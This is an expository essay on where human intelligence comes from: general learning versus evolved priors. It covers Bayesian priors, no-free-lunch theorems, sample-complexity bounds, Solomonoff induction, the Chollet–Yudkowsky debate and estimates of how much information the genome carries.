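# Evolved Priors and General Reasoning as Sources of Human Intelligence

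## The two-part model of intelligence and its rivals

Human intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, including problems that none of our ancestors met. A simple model divides it into two parts. One is a general inference engine, a procedure for learning and reasoning that works in many domains and contains no knowledge specific to any of them. The other is knowledge about the world that evolution and development before birth put in place. The model does not specify how much each part contributes, which people have long debated. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) puts Plato on the side of nature and Aristotle on the side of nurture. Today the debate continues in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI). AI researchers can build learners with and without built-in knowledge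 and compare them.

### Learning to drive

A teenager who has never driven needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn, while the self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled pieces of data, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun puts the practice needed at 20 hours for a person, hundreds of thousands of hours for programs that imitate human drivers, and millions for programs that learn by trial and error. Self-driving systems have since become much better drivers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, so its systems still get far more practice than people do,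 even where the gap in skill has shrunk.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, attributes the 20 hours to the learning procedure. In a comment under the essay, he says that no generic learning algorithm available today could become a competent driver with 30 hours of practice, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. The essayist replied with a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system would match a human driver after about two years of varied real driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

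The credit could instead go to inherited assumptions. *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby's (1993) introduction to the field that studies the mind as a product of natural selection, describes driving as a by-product of neural circuits that evolved to solve other problems. Skateboarding is similarly a by-product of the sense of balance that walking on two legs required. On this view, the teenager can already judge distances, detect motion and guess what other people intend before getting into the car.

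Earlier learning could also explain why the teenager learns so quickly. LeCun himself thinks that people learn quickly because they have a model of the world in their heads, which they start building in the first months of life. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the same point in AI terms. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, uses broad data, and fine-tuning is the short stage that adapts the model to a task. In these terms, the teenager's 20 hours are fine-tuning that follows nearly two decades of pretraining.

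The 20 hours are consistent with all these explanations. Someone with a mediocre learning procedure and excellent assumptions could pass the driving test on the same day as someone with a brilliant procedure and poor assumptions.

### Bayes' rule and the prior

Probability theory makes this exact. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a learner should have in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

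P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gave *h* before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if *h* is true. P(d) is the overall probability of the data, which is the sum of the likelihoods under every hypothesis the learner considers, each multiplied by its prior. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of *h* after seeing the data.

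Suppose two learner drivers, Ana and Ben, see a dark shape at the side of the road that is either a dog or a rubbish bag. The shape twitches. Both believe that a dog would twitch at any given moment with probability 0.6, and a bag in the wind with probability 0.2. Ana's prior probability that the shape is a dog is 0.5, and Ben's is 0.05.

- Ana's posterior is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.
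- Ben's posterior is (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 0.14.

Ana concludes that it is probably a dog and Ben that it is probably a bag, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If the shape keeps twitching, and each twitch is independent of the others, Ben's probability that it is a dog rises to about 0.32 after two twitches, 0.59 after three and 0.81 after four. He needs four observations to become as confident as Ana was after one, so a prior can stand in for data. But if the shape had been a bag, Ana would have needed more observations than Ben to become confident of that. A driver whose prior for the dog was exactly zero would never come to believe it was a dog, whatever the shape did.

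The calculation is the same wherever the priors came from. Ben's 0.05 might be an evolved prior, encoded in his genome through natural selection, or he might have learned it during a childhood spent on streets full of rubbish bags. Learners use the posterior from earlier experience as the prior for later experience, so examining a learner at a single moment doesn't reveal whether a prior evolved or was learned.

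People probably do not store explicit lists of probabilities, so researchers often use a broader term, inductive bias. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) gives the usual definition from machine learning: anything other than the data that influences the conclusion a system reaches. Such a bias leads a learner to favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A Bayesian prior is one way to state a bias explicitly, but a network's wiring or learning rule can also create one.

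Cosmides and Tooby use Bayes' rule as an example of a rule that a mind cannot rely on alone. It applies equally to medical diagnosis, card games and hunting, so it contains nothing that would help with hunting in particular. They argue that evolved problem-solvers come with "crib sheets". A Bayesian can fairly answer that the rule always needs a prior, and that a crib sheet is simply a good prior. This answers half the objection, but Bayes' rule weighs hypotheses without supplying them. The number of possible explanations for what happens on a road grows rapidly as factors combine, so a learner also needs something to narrow them down to the few worth checking.

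### Where a person's knowledge comes from

"Knowledge the learner already has" covers at least four sources:

- The genome, which, as Zador stresses, encodes rules for wiring up a brain and no behaviours directly.
- Life before birth, which includes both the activity that the growing nervous system generates by itself and whatever the fetus hears or feels.
- The individual's own learning after birth.
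- Culture, meaning what a person takes over from other people.

Experimenters can sometimes pull these apart in animals. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and Zador cites experiments in which pups grew up with foster mothers of the other species and still dug the burrows of their biological parents. The foster mother's example cannot explain that. (An influence in the womb still could, in principle, since fostering starts after birth.)

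The sources of the teenage driver's skill are hard to separate. Her genome supplied the rules for building a visual system that can recover depth, and in childhood she learned how pedestrians behave. Culture supplied the road signs, the instructor, and a car designed for human hands and eyes. Griffiths treats teaching as a way to work around the limited time in a human life, because a teacher can choose the best data for the learner. An instructor can therefore teach her more in 20 hours of well-chosen situations than she would learn in 20 random hours on the road.

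Cosmides and Tooby would object to dividing credit between genes and environment. They write that every trait of an individual is a joint product of the two, and that asking which matters more is like asking whether a rectangle's length or width contributes more to its area. They are right that a percentage such as "the driver's skill is 40% genetic" is meaningless. But other questions do have answers, such as how much information each source could carry, or how many hours a learner would need without one of them.

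### Innate and present at birth

A trait is innate if the genome and its developmental programme specify it, whether or not it is present at birth. Babies have no teeth or beards, as Cosmides and Tooby point out, but nobody thinks people learn to grow them. An innate mental capacity could likewise mature at any age. A newborn who turns towards its mother's voice may have learned that voice in the womb, so a response present at birth need not be innate.

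So a newborn's performance on a task does not prove whether the ability is innate or learned. But the argument from teeth also makes nativism, the view that much of the mind is innate, harder to test. If a capacity that first appears at age four may have come in like a molar, its late onset no longer counts against nativism. Testing the view then requires other evidence, such as how the capacity develops in children who missed the relevant experience.

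### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador describes natural selection as a kind of learning, an outer loop that contains ordinary learning as an inner loop. The outer loop runs over generations. Each individual is a trial, the number of its offspring is the feedback, and the genome carries the result forward. The inner loop runs within one lifetime and changes the connections between neurons directly. Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining an AI system on a larger data set. Training an artificial neural network from random connections has to do the work of both loops in a single run. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples. Comparing this training only with a child's learning leaves out the evolution that came before the child.

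Selection favours a mixture of innate and learned behaviour. Zador illustrates the advantage of innate behaviour with two imagined species. Species X performs at 98% of its mature level from birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end at the same level, X outcompetes Y because more of its young survive that month and they breed sooner. But where conditions change within a lifetime, learning can reach a higher level than any fixed behaviour. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local groves are. Selection also shapes the learning procedure itself, which complicates the two-part model because the inference engine is as much a product of evolution as the evolved priors are.

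Culture does not fit neatly into either loop. Individuals cannot pass on what they learn through their genes, and brains cannot copy their contents directly to one another, so without culture each lifetime of learning would be lost. Griffiths notes that a human player of the board game Go can draw on what earlier generations worked out and wrote down. *Biases are engines of cognition*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, treats culture as a second search process, more directed than evolution, that began once evolved biases had added up to a general intelligence.

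### Five positions

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, a later book chapter, Cosmides and Tooby separate dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems well, as a bat's sonar does, from improvisational intelligence, which copes with new ones. They say people have both kinds, but most intelligent human behaviour comes from a large number of dedicated programs, or modules, for such things as grammar, food aversion and finding one's way. Improvisation might then arise from bundling many of these in an architecture that keeps track of which information holds only here and now. They call the question of how this could work a profound puzzle, and it applies to learning to drive, which is clearly improvisational.

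The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke defends a much shorter list. In her core knowledge hypothesis, infants start with a few separate systems for representing objects, agents, number, space and social partners, and later knowledge builds on these.

Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, takes nearly the opposite view from Cosmides and Tooby. He proposes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. The innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits. He admits that the architecture acts as a prior and could always include inborn abilities, but he expects that prior to hold a tiny amount of information, measured in bits, compared with what the brain later learns. He also argues that people's failure to learn some things in practice would not refute him, because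 it may show only limited capacity, just as an old, slow processor is still a general-purpose computer. This is true, but it makes his hypothesis about as hard to refute as the argument from teeth makes the rival hypothesis.

Byrnes's model in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* combines large-scale learning, in areas such as the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), with specific evolved reflexes, in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises these as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Cannell's model is fairly similar because it also includes innate reward machinery, but Byrnes gives that machinery far more specific content.

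The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes look for sources of human intelligence outside the individual, in knowledge that accumulates across people and generations. Heyes goes further than Henrich, arguing that people also acquire from one another some of the mental tools they use to think and learn.

| Position | What exists before learning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
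| Many evolved modules (Cosmides and Tooby) | A large set of special-purpose programs, some of which mature late | Easy learning on problems that ancestors faced and harder learning elsewhere; damage that removes one ability and spares others |
| Core knowledge (Spelke) | A few systems for objects, agents, number, space and social partners | The same few expectations in all infants, before experience could have taught them |
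| Universal learner (Cannell) | Learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture, a few simple circuits | Brain areas that take on new work when their input changes; reasoning errors that depend on education |
| Learned core, innate drives (Byrnes) | Learning areas without useful content, plus inborn drives and reflexes | Specific inborn reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem; no inborn knowledge of the world in the cortex |
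| Culture as main source (Henrich, Heyes) | Fairly general learning abilities and a strong tendency to learn from others | Large differences in skill between societies; poor performance by clever people cut off from what others know |

These positions overlap more than a table can show. Spelke's systems could exist alongside Byrnes's drives if the systems lie outside the parts of the brain that he thinks start empty. Those who attribute human intelligence to culture still have to explain what equips a child to learn from others. The clearest conflict, between the many-modules and universal-learner views, is largely over how much specific content the genome contributes.

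The answer matters to people who hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and to people who worry that someone will. If human intelligence comes mostly from a compact inference engine, a small group might discover it and run it cheaply. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* quotes a guess by Byrnes that an AGI could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. If human intelligence comes mostly from evolved priors and long experience, which is the view the essay favors, developers have to recreate both with a great deal of computation, and governments that regulate large computing facilities keep some control over the process. The answer also affects what motives an AGI would have. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* attributes to Byrnes the view that all human motives, including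 kind ones, ultimately rest on evolved steering mechanisms. On that view, a machine that copied only the learning part of the brain would have no such motives unless its designers wrote them into its reward function.

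## Mathematical arguments about learning with and without prior knowledge

A learner that assumes nothing about the world cannot learn anything about it. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century when he asked what could justify the belief that past patterns will continue. David Wolpert formalized it in the 1990s in the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems prove something narrower than the claim that general intelligence cannot exist, though people have since cited them as proof of it.

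### Why no learner wins on average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example small enough to check by hand in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty (1) or not (0), knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. Three mornings have 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learner is any rule that turns the record so far into a guess. Seven records are possible before a guess (nothing yet, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners.

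Two of them, the repeater and the switcher, both guess 1 on the first morning. After that, the repeater guesses that today will be like yesterday, and the switcher guesses the opposite.

| History | Repeater's mistakes | Switcher's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

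The repeater does no better overall, although it looks more sensible. It gets every guess right on 111 but every guess wrong on 010. All 128 learners have the same spread of results: no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two on three, and three on the last. This is because half of the histories that fit any record so far continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so any guess is right half the time.

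Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning in general. Take every possible function *f* from inputs to outputs and give each the same probability. Then for any training data *d* and any two learning algorithms A and B,

E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

where the error counts only inputs outside the training data. (This holds for the most common measure of error, though not for every measure.) As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), no classifier then does better on new cases than random guessing. Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart in 1997 for search algorithms, which look for the input with the best output.

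The result depends on how one takes the average. If every history of breakfasts is equally likely, a thousand good breakfasts in a row give no reason to expect another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that giving all functions equal probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For search, Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that for each function, the set also includes every reshuffling of that function's outputs among its inputs. A set of maps of hilly country is not closed under permutation, because neighbouring points on real land have similar heights and most reshufflings would destroy that similarity. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problems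 of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition.

Wolpert does not claim that the world is uniform either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats the uniform average as a tool for finding out what a learner needs. An algorithm's expected performance is a sum over functions:

expected performance of A = Σ P(f) × (performance of A on f)

Here P(f) is the probability of each function in the world where the algorithm has to work. An algorithm does well if it suits the functions that are probable there. Knowing that the real P(f) is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm, because a non-uniform P(f) could favour either of two rivals. Wolpert's best example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several algorithms on data kept out of training and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Over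 all possible functions, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation does, if each win is weighted by its size. So even this common scientific practice rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has yet formalised.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that no one need accept that all algorithms are equivalent until Wolpert justifies the equal weights. Without the weights, he can still make the weaker claim that for every learner that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it fails and some other learner succeeds. But they point out that many standard algorithms take in both data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses to consider. We can judge such an algorithm by how well it does with whichever model it is given. This is very close to the two-part model of human intelligence. An inference engine can be entirely general as long as something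 else, such as evolution or earlier learning, supplies the set of hypotheses.

### How much data a prior can save

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs a prior, but not how much it gains from a good one. *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) proves a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that helps quantify this gain.

Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules for when to brake, and one of them is correct. It sees *m* independent examples of the same kind as the scenes it will meet later, and it picks any rule that fits them all. It wants an error rate of at most ε on new scenes, and it accepts a probability δ of failing through bad luck. IISc's *Lecture-06*, a set of notes from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the number of examples that is always enough:

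m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof bounds the probability that a bad rule, one with an error rate above ε, fits all *m* random examples. A bad rule fits a single example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

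Now let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so that the learner wants a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right 95% of the time. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify the correct rule, there are 2^1000 candidates, and the learner needs (693.1 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 14,000 examples. If correct prior knowledge has already settled 980 of those bits, only 2^20 candidates remain, about a million, and the learner needs (13.9 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 370 examples. Each unknown bit adds about 14 examples. The 980 bits of prior knowledge would fit into about 120 characters of plain text.

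These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real learner may need fewer examples. They also leave out computing time. No computer could check 2^1000 rules one by one, but checking a million is easy, so the prior reduces computing time far more than it reduces the number of examples needed.

All this assumes that the prior is correct. If the true rule is not among the million on the shortlist, the learner may find that no rule fits, and the best it can do is pick the one that fits most often. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the bound for this case, which has 2ε² in place of ε:

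m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With 20 unknown bits, that comes to about 3,700 examples, ten times as many, for a weaker guarantee that the rule's error rate on new scenes is at most five percentage points above its error rate on the practice scenes. If the best rule on the shortlist is wrong about 30% of scenes, the learner will be wrong about at least 30% of them however long it practises, just as no evidence could convince the driver whose prior probability for a dog was exactly zero.

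The learner can avoid this, with few extra examples, by favoring the shortlist without ruling out other rules. Suppose it gives half its prior probability to the million shortlisted rules, spreads the other half over all 2^1000 rules, and always picks the most probable rule that fits the data. The same proof works with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, where P(h) is the prior probability of the correct rule. If that rule is on the shortlist, the learner needs about 383 examples instead of 370. If it isn't, the learner needs about 14,000, roughly what it would have needed with no shortlist. So a strong prior can help a lot when it is right and do little harm when it is wrong, provided it gives some probability to every rule and the learner has the computing power to search beyond the shortlist.

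### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computable explanation of its data. It is the closest anyone has come to defining a purely general inference engine.

Its hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program *p* that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The probability of seeing a sequence *x* is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

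M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The learner calculates the probability that the next bit will be *b* by dividing M(xb) by M(x). This is Bayes' rule again, with a likelihood of 1 for programs that fit the data and 0 for programs that don't.

If some program generates a sequence of bits, a learner that weighs the possible programs by length can predict the sequence with no more mistakes than its Kolmogorov complexity, the length ℓ in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised agents, includes this result. The learner gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with a total of at most 1, and predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. Each mistake rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so after *k* mistakes at most 2^(−k) is left. The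 shortest correct program is never ruled out and keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ), so *k* cannot exceed ℓ. If the world runs on a 1,000-bit program, for example, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it keeps predicting.

The choice of programming language can act as prior knowledge here, because a program's length depends on it. The invariance theorem limits this effect, because switching to another universal machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Leike notes that the number of mistakes therefore also changes by at most a constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows this with the results of a million coin flips, which almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. If the language gains one short command that prints exactly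 that sequence, the sequence's complexity drops to a few bits.

The choice of reference machine is itself a prior, and it could hold any amount of knowledge. A machine with short commands for solid objects and three-dimensional space would quickly learn to predict what happens on a road. One could describe evolved priors as a reference machine produced by natural selection, in which case how much people know at birth is how much knowledge is built into that machine.

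The effect of a poor choice of machine fades for a learner that only predicts, but it may be permanent for one that acts. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and the agent can keep such a bias forever because it explores too little. For example, an agent that starts out convinced that leaving the room is fatal will stay there and never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter also examine a proposed measure of intelligence that scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. If the measure defines simplicity with a different machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while any computable agent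 can score close to the maximum under a suitable choice of machine. One could require a "natural" machine, such as one that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but Leike points out that somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run, because finding the weights requires knowing which programs ever output the sequence, and no procedure can determine that for every program. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm, because a computation can only approach its choices in the limit. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better on Earth. He adds that Google's self-driving software would do worse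 than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

### The 2017 exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet used the no free lunch theorem to argue against general intelligence and the prediction that an AI could improve itself until it was far beyond human level. He argued that no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems, so intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, such as being an octopus or being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and a mouth that sucks.

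Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point is that "all possible problems" includes an overwhelming number of patternless ones that never occur in the real universe. People can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the Moon has a lot in common with the Earth. For example, electrons have the same charge in both places.

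He illustrates this with coins. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead starts from the assumption that every bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads the probability

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 probability of heads, or about 0.67. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.73, the rule's estimate gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips, and the rule works equally well if the true probability is 0.07. But a person can notice that a coin is repeating heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and a Solomonoff inductor would be more general still. On a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, none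 of them has to do much worse than a rule that always answers 50%.

This refutes the no-free-lunch argument. Generality comes in degrees, and a learner can become much more general while performing worse only in worlds that don't exist. But this doesn't show that people are general learners with little built-in knowledge. Yudkowsky says that starting with the right answer is not much of an advantage over Laplace's rule "unless the first coinflips are very important to your future survival". For a young animal they often are, which is why Zador's species X outcompetes species Y.

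Chollet's octopus example can't distinguish an evolved prior that experience can overrule from one that it can't, because a brain with either would struggle at first in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky allows that the brain's movement areas might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control any other body. They might also be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also begins at 0.73, but after another thousand flips of a coin with a bias of 0.07, its estimate would be about 0.13. It would have learned most of what it needed to, though a learner without those imaginary flips would be at 0.07 by then.

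### Do real problems share enough structure?

Yudkowsky asserted that the universe is orderly enough for one learner to do well across it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

The researchers start with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If somebody labels a large dataset at random, then almost certainly no model of limited size can predict the labels appreciably better than chance, because random labels have no description much shorter than the labels themselves. Fewer than one random bit string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real labels can often be shortened far more than this. The researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and collections of photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. On most of the tables, and on the photographs,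 the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the plain list of labels.

Next they deliberately gave a learner the wrong prior. Convolutional networks are designed for images, and their design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still learned to classify these pictures well, and the researchers could explain most of that performance by the networks' bias towards simple solutions.

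This preference for simpler sequences exists before any training. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences with GPT-2, an early language model, while its connections were still random, and on average the sequences were simpler than chance would produce. Trained models had a stronger preference. The larger GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas that generate them grew more complex, though it could have learned this from its training text. A short formula such as (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on.

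These results support Yudkowsky on the point in dispute, with some reservations. People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so datasets are probably more orderly than the world at large. A preference for simplicity is also still a prior. Wolpert makes this objection to earlier work that used Kolmogorov complexity to argue against his no free lunch theorems. He says that work assumes a particular prior and then shows that some algorithms are better under it, which is consistent with the theorems. The experiment with tables shows that a network with the wrong specialised prior can learn, but not that it learns as quickly as one with the right prior. In the braking example, the learner that needs 370 scenes and the one that needs 14,000 both eventually learn the task.

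Goldblum and colleagues also point out that useful biases can be very compact. The code for one nearly state-of-the-art vision network is only 280 characters long. That count excludes the large software library the code calls on, but the example still shows that a designer who already has general-purpose parts can specify a good architecture with very little extra information. Their finding does not extend to every simple problem. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation per input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

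### Intelligence as efficient learning

Two years after the exchange, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet conceded that the no free lunch theorem averages over a uniform distribution of problems and that the problems of our universe don't fit it. He still calls human intelligence highly specialised, but now mostly on empirical grounds. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet attributes such gaps to evolved mechanisms for navigation. But people also look for short routes throughout their lives and almost never for long ones, so practice could explain some of the difference.

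He then defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

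The definition is most useful for comparing systems whose priors and experience are known or equal, and Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to approximate those conditions. The definition is harder to apply to the teenage driver. Her 20 hours of driving are easy to count, but scoring her intelligence also requires a list of what she knew beforehand, and people disagree about how much of that came from evolution. Chollet takes his list from Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis, but acknowledges that psychologists have not established the exact set of human priors.

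He also has to decide which priors count as knowledge and which as intelligence. He treats assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes precede effects, as part of intelligence, and thinks a test should not correct for them. He treats assumptions about objects or numbers as knowledge that a test should correct for. But he concedes that the boundary is partly subjective, and that one could put the brain's machinery for navigation on either side. The two-part model has the same problem, because one can count a general expectation about the world as either knowledge or part of the inference engine.

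The formal version has a further weakness. Chollet measures how hard it is to generalise from training to a new task as a ratio:

difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

The denominator, H(solution), is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces that solution given the best solution to the training examples. A ratio near 0 means training supplies nearly all of the solution, and a ratio near 1 means it hardly helps. Gurevich objects that these lengths depend on the programming language, as they do in Solomonoff induction. If the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, they are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1. Also, no computer can calculate the lengths in general. Gurevich concludes that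 the formulas are at best an inspiration, and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on them.

The argument about generality returned in December 2025, between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that general intelligence does not exist, since human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Chollet had already distinguished the two in 2019, defining universality as covering every task that could practically be tackled in this universe, and generality as covering the range of tasks people deal with. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. A learner can be general in what it can eventually learn and specialised in what it learns quickly, and people could well be both.

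Chollet thinks human tasks are the only sensible measure of intelligence for now. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a measure that applies equally to people and machines. He compares six existing definitions, including learning efficiency, and prefers the ability to predict, adding the ability to benefit from those predictions. This avoids needing a list of priors. But a system that predicts well because of built-in knowledge could then score the same as one that had to learn everything, even if only the second could cope with a world nobody had prepared it for.

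## How much knowledge the genome can carry

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can be any of four chemical letters. It takes two bits to specify one of four letters, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the second is so similar to the first that it adds little. This space has to hold the instructions for the rest of the body as well as nearly everything evolution contributes to a person's mind, including the evolved priors and the design of the inference engine.

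### How much of the genome is in use

Most of this space appears to hold nothing that matters for survival. Biologists estimate the useful share by looking for constraint, meaning DNA that changes more slowly than the rest because natural selection removes harmful mutations from it. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes and looked for stretches with unusually few insertions and deletions. Their 8.2% is about 254 million base pairs, or 64 megabytes. An earlier comparison of people with 33 other mammals, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, put the share at about 7%. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, convert that 7% into 49 megabytes, using a slightly smaller figure for the whole genome, and equate this to the text of about 80 average-length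 English books.

These estimates could be too low, because comparisons between distant species miss DNA that became useful recently. Rands and colleagues found that useful DNA outside the protein-coding genes is gained and lost quickly as species evolve. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory DNA (which controls when and where genes are active) that natural selection has preserved only in primates. In data from 141,456 people, the genes that this DNA probably controls had fewer disabling mutations than expected, which suggests that the DNA is important.

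The estimates could also be too high, because two bits per letter is a maximum. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that several sequences can often do the same job. But they add that DNA that shows no detectable selection could still hold a lot of information in total, if very many sites each have a slight effect.

Peck and Waxman have a deeper objection to counting constrained letters. In their model, a population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and evolves until no single change would improve it. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further single change does harm, so every letter is now constrained, and counting them gives 10 million bits of information. But selection has replaced only about 17 letters, and the rest are as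 random as at the start. Genes in real organisms interact a great deal, though presumably not to this extreme. The 64 megabytes is therefore a rough working figure, and 775 megabytes is the only firm limit.

### No room for a list of synapses

Even the firm limit is far too low for a list of the brain's connections. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying each synapse's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cortex alone would need at least 10¹⁵ bits.

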